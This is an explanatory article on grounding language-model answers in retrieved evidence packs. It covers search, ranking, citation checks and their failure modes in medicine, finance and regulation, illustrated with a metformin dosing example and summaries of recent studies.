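# Grounding language-model answers in retrieved evidence: evidence packs, citation checks and how they fail in medicine and other regulated fields

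## From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software first searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question. It then gives the model that material along with the question, and the model writes an answer. In some systems, the software fixes the set of sources, called an evidence pack, before the model writes anything, and the model must cite those sources and no others. Such systems are useful to doctors, lawyers, bankers and drug regulators because they often have to show where a statement came from.

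### Answering from memory

A language model is trained to predict the next word in web pages, books and scientific papers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, and whatever the text contained about a drug ends up spread across them. No parameter stores the link between a certain dose limit and the guideline it came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to ordinary training practice, which neglects the link between a fact and its source. A model will still write a reference when someone asks for one, because it can predict a reference like any other text, and some of those references are fabricated.

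Different training can narrow the gap. Khalifa and colleagues generated 100,000 documents about fictitious people, inserted an identifier into each, and then taught a model to answer questions and name the source document. The model did reasonably well even on documents it had never practised citing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, which made the task harder. When they only added a title to the end of each document, their models could cite titles for memorised quotations but rarely for paraphrased facts. Training on many restatements of each fact raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. In their tests, GPT-4.1, a commercial model, gave far more correct answers than their small models but cited sources less reliably.

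*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with a finished answer and finds stretches of it that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches some 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. For a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, for example, it brings up web pages with the same words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or as supporting evidence or a citation for it. A common phrase may appear on thousands of pages, and the match does not show which of them, if any, the model learned it from.

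Retrieval avoids the question of what a model's parameters contain by giving the model documents to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They listed provenance among the field's open problems and gave the model a second memory outside its parameters, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million pieces of 100 words. For each question, a search component picked out the closest few pieces, and the model received them with the question and wrote an answer. People can inspect such a collection, read what the search found, and replace a page when the facts change, without retraining the model.

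Even with retrieval, a model can still answer from what it learned in training. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' model gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage. It does help on a quiz, but it complicates matters for a doctor who wants to know which guideline an answer rests on.

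### One question, from search to reader

A doctor wants to know whether to start metformin, a common drug for lowering blood sugar, in a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size, and 38 is well below normal. In people whose kidneys work poorly, metformin can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The records that follow are real, but the evidence pack and the answer are illustrative.

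The software begins by turning the question into a search. *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) describes a working system that does this for PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, with more than 35 million references. A language model proposes terms from PubMed's controlled indexing vocabulary, such as those for metformin and chronic kidney disease, and joins them with AND and OR. It then reads the titles and abstracts that come back, drops terms that add nothing, and searches again. Refining the query this way seems to improve accuracy. On a set of medical research questions, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 75.20% right with no retrieval. It got 73.28% right when it wrote one query and used whatever came back, which Zhang and colleagues suspect included weakly related papers. Their full system reached 78.32%.

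The candidate pool is everything the search returns. For the metformin question, it might hold dozens of items, including drug labels, guidelines, trials, and papers on metformin that have nothing to do with kidneys. The pool can also be empty. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) covers 191 questions on Mexican regulation. Its search kept up to three passages per question, all above a set similarity score, and kept none for 56 of the questions.

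After the search has scored each candidate passage, many systems use a reranker, a slower and more thorough scorer, to reorder the candidates. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) follows this sequence for biomedical documents and sends only the top passages to the model.

The software then shortens the list and freezes what is left. Packs can be very small. The clinical system in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) takes the three closest matches from a collection of 19 entries about blood-test patterns and forbids the model to cite anything else. Suppose the metformin pack also has three records.

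Record A is a safety notice of 8 April 2016 from the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016). The FDA rules out metformin for patients with an eGFR below 30 and advises against starting it in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. It tells doctors to weigh the benefits against the risks if a patient already taking metformin later falls below 45.

Record B, ACP (2022), is the American College of Physicians' summary of a consensus statement by the American Diabetes Association and KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney disease guidelines. The statement recommends metformin for patients with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease whose eGFR is at least 30, with the dose cut to 1,000 mg a day when eGFR is between 30 and 44.

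Record C is the full diabetes guideline from KDIGO (2022). It is 127 pages long and includes a figure showing metformin dosing by kidney function.

Each record needs a version as well as a name. In 2026 KDIGO released a draft revision of its guideline for public comment, including the chapter on drug treatment, so "the KDIGO guideline" will soon be ambiguous. *RELOOP* (2025), a system for questions that need several searches, gives every packed item an identifier, a source with its version, the text, and the positions of the text's first and last characters.

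The model then writes the answer, typically under instructions like those in *AuthTrace* (2026), a test of question answering on Chinese prose that also uses the term "evidence packs". Its prompt numbers the texts, forbids invention, and requires the model to say openly when the evidence is insufficient. Citation placement varies between systems. The medical literature system in *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) attaches citations to each sentence. An answer to the doctor's question might read: "The FDA advises against starting metformin at this eGFR (A). A 2022 consensus recommends it down to an eGFR of 30, at 1,000 mg a day for this patient (B)."

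The labels may be internal names rather than scholarly references. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives a sample answer to a patient with diarrhoea after starting metformin, and each claim in it ends with the name of a retrieved source, such as a section of the FDA label. According to a note, these names are entries in the system's own index, so a reader may need the system itself to look them up.

A citation check runs after the model has written the answer, or sometimes while it is still writing. Code can confirm that records A and B are in the pack. A second language model can judge whether each claim follows from the retrieved text, as in the hybrid framework for biomedical documents, or a pharmacist can read both records. The answer reaches the doctor only after this check, with one authority against starting the drug and another in favour of a lower dose.

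Five terms from this walk-through carry most of the weight in what follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the metformin question |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One retrievable item with its own identifier | The safety notice from the FDA |
| Passage | The stretch of a record that the model sees or that a citation points to | The sentence in the FDA notice that advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 |
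| Claim | A statement in the answer that someone can check against a source | The FDA advises against starting metformin at an eGFR of 38 |
| Citation | A pointer from a claim to a record or passage | The label A after that claim |
| Evidence pack | The set of records that the software fixes before the model answers, with identifiers, versions and order; the answer may cite nothing else | Records A, B and C |

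An answer that cites a specific passage is easier to check than one that cites a whole record. If it cites the dosing figure in record C, the doctor has to look at one chart instead of 127 pages.

### Why regulated fields want the trail

Unlike most people who use a chatbot, a doctor may have to defend its answer months later to a colleague, a patient's family or an inquiry, and "the software recommended it" will not be enough. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, connect this need to justify decisions to evidence-based medicine, the movement that since the 1990s has asked doctors to combine their own skill with the best external evidence. They point out that older decision-support programs followed fixed rules from guidelines, so a person could retrace the path from the patient's data to the advice, which is not possible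 with a language model. They propose tying every claim to an authoritative source and logging every step from the doctor's question to the final text. They present no prototype, so the paper is better evidence of what people in medicine want from such a system than of what works.

Alu and Oluwadare mention that financial institutions routinely require logs that reveal tampering. An auditor who asks why a bank made a decision wants to see the information the bank had at the time and to know that nobody has changed it since. In law, sources are checked sooner, because a lawyer who relies on a precedent has to present it to a judge, and the other side will read it too.

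Drug regulators were leaving this kind of trail long before language models. The FDA's metformin notice names the two petitions that asked for a review, one from Yale University and one from a group of doctors in New York. It lists twelve studies and identifies the four that support the finding that metformin is safe for patients with mildly reduced kidney function and some with moderately reduced function. The other eight are cited to show that doctors were already prescribing the drug outside the limits on the label. Anyone who disagrees with the FDA's kidney-function limit therefore knows which papers to read first. A cited answer from a language model should also show readers which sources to check if they doubt a claim, and some laws now encourage this by requiring record-keeping.

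### The argument for relying on a cited answer

A doctor who relies on the metformin answer acts on it without repeating the search herself. Working citations alone don't justify doing so. The full argument for relying on the answer has seven premises.

1. The pack holds the evidence that matters. For the metformin question, that means at least the FDA's position and the 2022 consensus, in versions that still apply.
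2. Each citation names a record in the pack. The labels A and B lead to real records that the software supplied.
3. The cited passage supports the whole claim. If a claim gives a drug, an eGFR range and a daily dose, the passage establishes all three.
4. The answer relied on the evidence it cites. Had record B put the lower limit at 45, the answer would have come out differently.
5. The evidence taken together justifies the claim. A plain "yes, start metformin" would have to survive record A as well as record B.
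6. The checks keep their meaning when developers tune systems to pass them. A higher score on a citation check still reflects better support.
7. Someone able to review the basis of the answer does so.

Therefore the reader may rely on the answer.

The conclusion depends on all seven premises, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For illustration, if each premise held for 95 answers in 100 and failures were independent, all seven would hold for about 70 answers in 100. Real failures probably cluster, since a poor search makes several premises fail at once, and clustering would raise the figure above 70, though never above 95. A system can therefore do well on every separate test and still fall short of the conclusion.

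The fourth premise is the least intuitive because it concerns how the model produced the answer, while the third compares one text with another. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Context or Knowledge* with a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The model may have taken the name from a document it was given or from its training, and the document can support the answer either way. The FDA published its metformin limits in 2016, so they may well be in the training data of current models. A correct citation to record A would look the same whether the model used the record or recalled the limits and added the citation afterwards. Knowing what was in the training data would not settle which of these happened. As *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) explains, a model may still draw its answer from a familiar document it has been given,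 and an unfamiliar document may resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall.

If the cited passage supports a claim and the evidence as a whole justifies it, the claim is a good one wherever the model got it. This reasoning is fair for a single answer whose sources somebody has read with care, but it is weaker for a system in daily use, where readers will open few of the citations and the records keep changing. When KDIGO finishes its revision and a hospital replaces the old guideline in its collection with the new one, a model that has been answering from memory may keep giving the old advice while citing the new guideline.

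## The evidence pack: what is fixed before the model answers

When a hospital replaces its diabetes guideline, someone should check which earlier answers relied on the old one. They can do this only if the software kept a record of exactly what the model received. The evidence pack can serve as that record because the software fixes its contents before the model answers and the answer may cite only what is in it. In the metformin example, a sentence that cites a fourth guideline breaks this rule even if the guideline is real and the sentence is true.

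Some researchers also use "evidence pack" for a reviewed unit that already contains an answer along with its sources. Someone has read and approved that answer before any doctor asks the question. With a pack of records, no one has approved the answer in advance, because the model has not written it yet.

### Packs that already contain an answer

Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, propose ready-made answers for pharmacists. They work with Pharmdata, the Brazilian company developing the system. Its library of package inserts and other official documents is running, but the part pharmacists would use is still a prototype. A language model divides each document into sections and helps draft answers from them, and a human curator accepts or rejects each draft.

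Their evidence pack has five parts, written EP = ⟨Q, R, P, L, C⟩. The table shows these parts for dipyrone, a medicine for pain and fever sold in Brazil as Novalgina.

| Part | What it holds | In the dipyrone example |
|---|---|---|
| Q, question | The question and its type, from a fixed list that includes indication, dosing and interaction | What the medicine is for (type: indication) |
| R, response | The answer, the conditions under which it holds, and the conditions under which it does not | Pain and fever in adults; holds for mild to moderate pain; does not hold for patients hypersensitive to dipyrone |
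| P, provenance | For each source, the document, its version, its hash and the sections used | The professional package insert of 16 January 2026, section 1.1 |
| L, limits | Disagreements between sources, gaps in the documents, dependence on the patient's circumstances, and questions on which the official sources are silent | Off-label uses not covered; consult a healthcare professional |
| C, curation | The status, the curator and the reason for the decision | Accepted, with curator and date |

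A pack is well-formed if it meets six conditions:

1. The question's type is on the fixed list.
2. The pack has at least one source.
3. Each hash matches the stored document at the stated version.
4. Each source entry points to at least one section of the document.
5. The limits are explicit, even where there is nothing to report.
6. An accepted or rejected pack names its curator and gives a written reason.

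The hash in the third condition is a short string that a standard formula, here SHA-256, computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, so anyone who holds the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it is the one the curator read. A matching hash does not show that the file is correct or that it belongs to the right product. The dipyrone example lists one registration number for Novalgina with the stored inserts and another in the product catalogue, without explaining the difference. There may be a good reason for it, but if it is an error, checking the hashes would not reveal it.

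The fifth condition separates "no gaps found" from a missing entry. On a hospital chart, "no known allergies" means that somebody asked, while a blank allergy box may mean that nobody did. An explicitly empty list of gaps is likewise a claim that the curator can get wrong and has to answer for. Neves and colleagues treat a missing entry as an error in the pack. Yet their own dipyrone example lists a gap and a dependence on circumstances but has no entry for disagreements between sources or for silences. They may have shortened it for print, but the omission matters because regulators disagree about dipyrone more than about most painkillers, and a reader cannot tell whether the curator looked for disagreement. Software could also satisfy the condition without any checking by filling every blank with "none found".

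None of the six conditions tests whether the response follows from the section it cites. A curator has to judge that, which is slow. The system holds 38 curated packs for five medicines, 37 of them accepted and one rejected. Changing an accepted pack creates a new version instead of overwriting the old one, and a rejected pack stays rejected, so the history remains readable. The method suits questions that pharmacists ask repeatedly. A question about one patient with an eGFR of 38 and four other medicines is unlikely to have an approved answer already.

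### Packs that the model receives as input

For questions that nobody has answered in advance, the software has to collect the evidence and let the model write the answer. The evidence can come from a single patient's chart. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome and explains the estimate from years of medical records. They tested it on autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and death within a year of leaving hospital. The children's records in the autism and ADHD tests averaged more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which few doctors have time to read.

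EviGen first splits the notes into chunks and adds the diagnostic codes. A small prediction program, trained on patients whose outcomes are known, retrieves the chunks that help it predict the outcome and calculates a probability. EviGen then scores each chunk by how much it moved that probability. The score is positive if the chunk raised the estimated risk and negative if it lowered it. In the paper's ADHD example, a note that the child's father, brother and sister have the condition scores +0.3614, and a note of birth at 32 weeks scores +0.2847. The highest-scoring chunks, with their identifiers and scores, form the evidence pack. Once the pack is fixed, a language model receives it along with the probability, and must write a summary, an exact quotation and a sentence of reasoning for each chunk. Code compares every quotation with the source note and flags mismatches.

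The scores describe the prediction program's calculations, so a high score does not make a chunk strong medical evidence. The pack also depends on what someone wrote down. Li and colleagues warn that the system may miss children with little in their records, who often have less access to care.

A pack prepared this way made the explanations much more faithful to the chart. Li and colleagues required each explanation to pass 22 checks, covering whether its quotations were real and whether its reasoning stayed within them. On the mortality data, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, passed all 22 in 6.1% of cases when it read the whole record, 13.7% with ordinary retrieval and 58.8% with EviGen's pack. EviGen's highest pass rate across all models and the three outcomes was 68.3%, so nearly a third of those explanations still failed at least one check.

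A further experiment separated the effect of which evidence is chosen from the effect of how the model receives it. Having the model reason chunk by chunk raised the pass rate by 9.7 to 21.2 percentage points across four models. Replacing chunks that resembled a search query with chunks that helped the prediction added another 3.4 to 11.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the chunk-by-chunk format, which any developer can copy without training a prediction program.

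The predictions improved less. For mortality, EviGen reached an AUC of 0.871, meaning it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 87% of the time. The best language model without special training reached 0.831, and one trained on the same outcomes reached 0.881. In a pilot, six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's explanations to a standard explanation and to the evidence pack and its scores alone. The students could not check the explanations against the charts, so their preference is weak evidence of accuracy.

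For a company rather than a patient, much of the evidence is on the open web. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system that a UK investment fund uses to screen start-ups that ask it for money. The software reads the start-up's pitch deck, looks the company up in the official register, and runs at most ten web searches from fixed templates. The templates cover the founders, news and funding, competitors, customers and the size of the market. For each search, the software opens the top two pages and keeps up to 4,000 characters of each. It numbers every source and then makes a single call to a language model, which rates the company and cites the sources by number. (A second call reviews the ratings and can only lower them.)

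Two analysts checked 240 cited claims in 20 of these reports against their sources. They found 84.2% fully supported, 9.2% partly supported and 4.2% unsupported, and they could not open the source for the remaining 2.5%. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Including checking and correction, an analyst spent 18.9 minutes on each application instead of 44.7. The sample is small and both analysts work with the fund, but the errors they found suggest that a fixed list of numbered sources does not by itself make the text built on it reliable.

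### Searching before the answer or during it

Many systems let the model search while it answers, so it can fetch another source partway through. Tang and Carson avoided this because two runs on the same pitch deck could then draw on different evidence. A model that has already written "metformin is suitable at this eGFR" can also keep searching until it finds a record that supports this. If the software fixes the pack first, the search ends before the model starts to answer. A log of every search would let an inspector discover a one-sided search afterwards, but would not prevent it.

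Searching during the answer lets the model pursue questions that only become apparent along the way. DealsFlow's templates contain no search for lawsuits, so it would find a patent dispute only by chance, through a search about something else. Li and colleagues compared EviGen with a system in which the language model kept writing new searches based on what it had found. EviGen did better on the mortality data, but it had also learned from patients' outcomes, so the comparison does not show whether it is better to search before or during the answer.

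A compromise is to search in several rounds and freeze the results before the model starts answering. PubMed Reasoner's search, which rewrites its query after reading the first abstracts, would fit this pattern. If the model then finds the pack insufficient, the software can build a second pack and restart the answer, keeping both packs.

A fixed pack prevents the model from changing its sources midway, provided the software gives it no other way to search. It also lets auditors inspect the evidence later, but how much they can inspect depends on what the software stored. At the screening stage, DealsFlow keeps the title and address of each source, the ratings and the name of the model, but not the text of the pages. If a page changes or disappears, an auditor can see where the evidence came from but can't read the original text. PRISMA's library keeps an exact copy of every document, which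 takes more storage but lets an auditor read the same text years later.

Fixing the evidence also lets evaluators mark different answers against the same standard. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a medical test from a "frozen evidence neighborhood" around a US guideline on lung cancer. Their software used this collection to produce 92 questions and 1,691 marking criteria. Because the collection was fixed, they could sort clinical cases by whether it settled the decision fully or only in part. That sorting would change if the collection kept growing. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, averaged 0.68 out of 1 on the fully supported cases and 0.45 on the partly supported ones. However, a model could lose marks for following a later revision of the guideline.

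Even when the pack is fixed before the model answers, repeating the search later can return different results. DealsFlow's queries follow templates, but it rotates between search engines, keeps results for only 24 hours, and searches a web that changes constantly. The wording of the answer can also vary, even with the same pack. Language models choose words partly at random, and Tang and Carson note that even with the randomness set to zero, a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input. They did not measure how much DealsFlow's ratings vary from run to run.

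The pack may also be incomplete. In the 20 reports, DealsFlow marked 32 categories of claim, such as customers or market size, as having no outside support. The analysts found that outside sources could have supported seven of these categories, and they listed nine important issues that the reports had missed.

A pack assembled after the event can also include evidence that was not available at the time. Tang and Carson tested DealsFlow on 142 investments that were at least three years old, using web searches with no date limit. Companies that went on to more than double in value had outside support for 63.6% of their factual categories, against 37.8% for those the fund wrote off. Tang and Carson could not tell whether the successful companies had more to show at the time or the press wrote about them later. Reconstructing what an investor or a doctor could have known on a given day requires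 copies of the sources from that day.

### Superseded, local and silent sources

Official rules make the definition harder to apply, because a real and accurately quoted document may no longer be in force or may never have applied to the person asking. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese official rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidy. Staff at public-service counters use it, and its collection comes from about 73,000 documents. Many have nearly identical titles and wording but come from different years or cities, so a text-similarity search cannot reliably tell them apart.

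DeepKnown records the differences when a document enters the collection. A model extracts the issuer, dates and document type, and people review the result. The system also stores which document replaced which, and the places, periods and kinds of applicant each one covers. When a question arrives, it removes documents that are out of force or out of scope before ranking the rest. A mistake in the stored dates could exclude the correct document, so DeepKnown filters out a document only when confidence in its extracted details is high. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time, and if there is still too little, it gives no conclusion.

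If a new guideline appears the day after the software freezes a pack, the pack is no longer a sound basis for new advice. It is still an accurate record of what the model had, and nobody should edit it. Replacements are best recorded outside the pack, where the record can change. PRISMA's library keeps the old version of a document and switches its marker from current to not current. It holds five successive versions of the Novalgina insert, the oldest from February 2024. DeepKnown stores replacement as a link between two documents, so a new document requires one new link and no changes to the old text. With either design, software could compare old packs with the list of current versions and warn the people who relied on those packs.

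Sometimes an older document is the right one. One of Wang and colleagues' test questions concerns a 2023 city guideline that expired in May 2025, after which a separate 2024 document applied. Someone who applied before May 2025 may still need the expired guideline. The pack therefore needs both the date the question is about and the date of the search.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepKnown against Google's Gemini File Search, a service that manages document upload and search for its customers. They gave both systems the same documents and 200 questions, each with a known source document. The questions were drawn at random from a larger published set, keeping its proportions of question types and jurisdictions. A language model, GPT-5.5, marked the answers against lists of expected points without being told which system had written each answer. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Gemini File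 Search 88.1, a difference of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8).

Fifteen of the Google service's answers scored zero. Six were empty, two got an automatic zero because they had no citations, and seven were wrong despite citing 13 documents on average. The service said that one district of Shenzhen pays a newly arrived doctoral graduate from a top university 80,000 yuan, but the rule provides 200,000. The widest gap between the systems was on 13 questions that the documents only partly answer, where DeepKnown scored 92.3 and the Google service 73.1.

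It is hard to say how much of this comes from the rules about versions and scope, because the two systems also use different models, indexes and answer templates. DeepKnown's developers ran the comparison. The eight empty or uncited answers alone could account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. Both systems correctly answered the question about the expired guideline. The marking model received only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and no separate citation data, so the scores do not show whether DeepKnown's citations support its claims. Every question had at least a partial answer in the documents, so the test did not measure whether DeepKnown declines to answer when the collection contains no answer. The results are a good reason to test a search service on one's own documents before trusting it, but they are weaker evidence for this remedy.

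Rules that apply in only one country require filtering the evidence by country, but the filter has to suit the question. According to Neves and colleagues, dipyrone is available without prescription in Brazil but banned in the United States, the United Kingdom and France because of its association with agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. They argue that a system built on foreign databases would wrongly present a legal Brazilian medicine as prohibited. Their argument holds for a pharmacist who asks whether she may sell the drug. If she asks whether it is dangerous, removing every foreign record would be a mistake, because its side effects are not limited to the countries that ban it. Neves and colleagues defend the Brazilian position with patient data, including a study of 384,668 patients that found no cases of agranulocytosis. A pack for the second question should include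 such studies from any country, along with the reasons other regulators gave for the ban.

The last difficulty is a source that does not mention the matter. A pharmacist may ask whether a patient can take two medicines together and find nothing about the combination in the package insert. Neves and colleagues argue that this absence is neither permission nor a sign of safety, and they classify it as a separate type, "normative silence". Their example is dipyrone for patients with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which some medicines destroy red blood cells. They report that the Novalgina insert does not address it. Recording the silence is better than omitting it, because a language model might otherwise guess. But it is difficult to reconcile with their fourth condition, which requires a pack to point to a section of the document, because a missing statement has no location. The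 sensible solution is to list the sections searched, which also shows how thorough the search was.

A model that receives only a few passages has even less evidence of what a document leaves out. Neves and colleagues mention an interaction between dipyrone and the blood thinner warfarin that their system ties to the Novalgina insert. A pack that held only the section on what the medicine is for would contain nothing about it. An answer based on that pack can state that the supplied passages do not mention warfarin. It can state that the insert does not mention warfarin only if a person or a program has searched the whole insert, and that there is no interaction only if the pack includes a study that looked for one.

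## Scoring and ranking candidate records

The passage about warfarin in the Novalgina insert reaches the pack only if the software ranks it above almost everything else in the collection. The software scores each candidate for how well it matches the question, sorts the candidates by score, and keeps only those at the top. The score may be based on shared words, similar meaning or both. It does not measure whether the passage is correct or comes from a good study.

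### Matching words

BM25, short for "Best Matching 25", is the usual way to score a passage by the words it shares with a question. Each word in the question adds an amount to the passage's score, and a rare word adds more than a common one. A passage that repeats the word scores higher, but each repetition adds less than the one before. As *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical RAG, explains, BM25 also adjusts for length, so that long passages do not win merely by containing more words. In symbols, the score of passage d for question q is:

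BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

The sum runs over every word t in the question. f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average length in the collection. IDF (inverse document frequency) is the weight for rarity:

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The developer sets k₁, which controls how quickly repeats of the word stop adding to the score, and b, which controls how much the passage's length affects the score.

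Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages, of which 50 contain "metformin" and 800 contain "patient". The weight for "metformin" is 2.99 and the weight for "patient" is 0.22, so a match on "metformin" adds about 13 times as much to the score as a match on "patient". With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, a single mention multiplies the weight by 1, two mentions by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the multiplier stays below 2.2 however many mentions there are.

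Developers choose different BM25 settings. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a comparison of search methods on documents that mix text and tables, sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) sets them to 0.9 and 0.4 and counts the words in titles twice. Two systems using BM25 can therefore rank the same passages differently, so an auditor needs the settings to reproduce a ranking.

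Word matching works well for drug names, gene names and company names, which people tend to write in one way. It fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. For example, the words "kidney disease" in a question don't raise the score of a passage on "renal impairment". Tables cause a related problem, because a cell that reads "1,000 mg" shares no words with a question about metformin. To address this, *From PDF to Evidence* (2026), a study of search in clinical guidelines, attaches the section title and the table's headers to each piece of text before indexing it.

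### Comparing meanings

Vector search can match "renal impairment" with "kidney disease". A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software computes the passages' vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector and looks for the passages with the nearest vectors. Bal and Puhan (2026) used vectors of 1,536 numbers in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

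The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction.

A passage that recommends metformin in kidney disease and one that warns against it may have similar vectors, because both are about the same drug and the same patients. Vector search can also match the wrong sense of a word. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested MedCPT, a vector search model trained on PubMed search logs. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", MedCPT returned passages about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and one of the language models then described her.

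The result also depends on how the software splits the documents. Bal and Puhan used chunks of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50 so that a sentence at a boundary is less likely to be cut in two. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can back clinical claims with exact quotations, kept whole sections for its vector search. For sections longer than 24,000 characters, the software averaged the vectors of several stretches, so a one-line warning would hardly change the average.

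### Merging the two lists

Because the two methods fail in different ways, many systems run both and merge the results. The scores themselves are hard to combine, since a passage may score 14.2 on word matching and 0.83 on cosine similarity, and these numbers have no common scale. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave the formula:

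RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + r(d))

The sum runs over the lists, r(d) is the position of record d in a list, and k is a constant. Cormack and colleagues set k to 60 after a pilot that merged results from 30 search configurations. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the relevant documents. The merged list scored 0.2072 with k at 0, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2098 at 500, while the best single configuration scored 0.2016. They concluded that 60 was near the optimum but that the choice was not critical.

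The constant 60 has since become a convention. *From PDF to Evidence* and Nourbakhsh and colleagues use it, as does *Self-MedRAG* (2026), which presents a medical question-answering system and describes the constant as standard practice. All three merge two lists, so a finding based on 30 lists may not apply to them. Such a large constant also gives more weight to appearing in both lists than to ranking high in one. A record that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A record in 60th place in both scores 2/120, or 0.0167, so it ranks higher. A warning in unusual wording that only the vector search finds can therefore rank below records that both searches place low.

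In an invented example of the whole calculation, a doctor asks about a drug for a patient with kidney disease, and the search returns four records. Record A describes the drug and its usual dose, B recommends it, C warns against it in kidney disease, and D mentions it in passing. The evidence pack has room for two.

| Record | Place by words | Place by vectors | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
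| A | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 | 0.03279 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.03200 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.03200 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 | 0.03125 |

Record A takes first place in the evidence pack, and record D is left out. Records B and C have the same fused score, but there is room for only one of them, so a separate tie-breaking rule is needed to determine whether the model receives B's recommendation or C's warning.

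### Reranking

Ordinary vector search computes the vectors for the question and the passage separately. A common kind of reranker, called a cross-encoder, processes the two together, so its score can reflect how well they match, for example whether a passage on metformin covers the level of kidney function in the question. It has to run once for every candidate, so it is practical only for a short list. Bal and Puhan's reranker scored 30 candidates and kept 10. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* merges word and vector results into 50 candidates, then uses a commercial reranker to cut these to 10.

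Reranking can change the order of passages a great deal. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a pilot with 25 questions on five papers about language models in medicine. For each question, a combined word and vector search returned 20 passages, the reranker reordered them, and the top five went to the model. Only 44 of the 500 passages (8.8%) kept their place, compared with about 5% expected from a random shuffle. The passage that the reranker put first had ranked sixth on average in the search results, and once as low as 16th. A random shuffle would give an average of about 10.5, so the two orders agreed to some extent.

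The pilot did not produce answers from the old order, so we can't tell whether the new order was better. A second language model judged all 200 claims in the answers to be supported by the retrieved passages, but no person checked its verdicts. The answers carried no source labels, so the perfect score does not cover citations.

Bal and Puhan compared plain vector search with and without reranking on 250 biomedical questions. Reranking raised their measure of how much of the retrieved material was relevant from 0.809 to 0.852, but lowered their measure of whether the passages held everything needed for the answer from 0.887 to 0.852. A reranker can only select from the candidates it receives, and here it seems to have removed some useful passages along with the irrelevant ones. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so either change could be due to chance.

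### Where to cut the list

The simplest cut-off is a fixed number of passages. Some systems also set a minimum score, as the search over Mexican regulation did. A short pack may omit the evidence that matters. *Verifiable by Construction* measured how often BM25 found the section known to contain the answer to a clinical question:

| Sections kept | Questions whose source section was among them |
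|---|---|
| 3 | 63.5% |
| 5 | 72.5% |
| 10 | 80.6% |

A pack of three sections would therefore leave out the right one for more than a third of the questions, and a pack of ten would still leave it out for about one in five.

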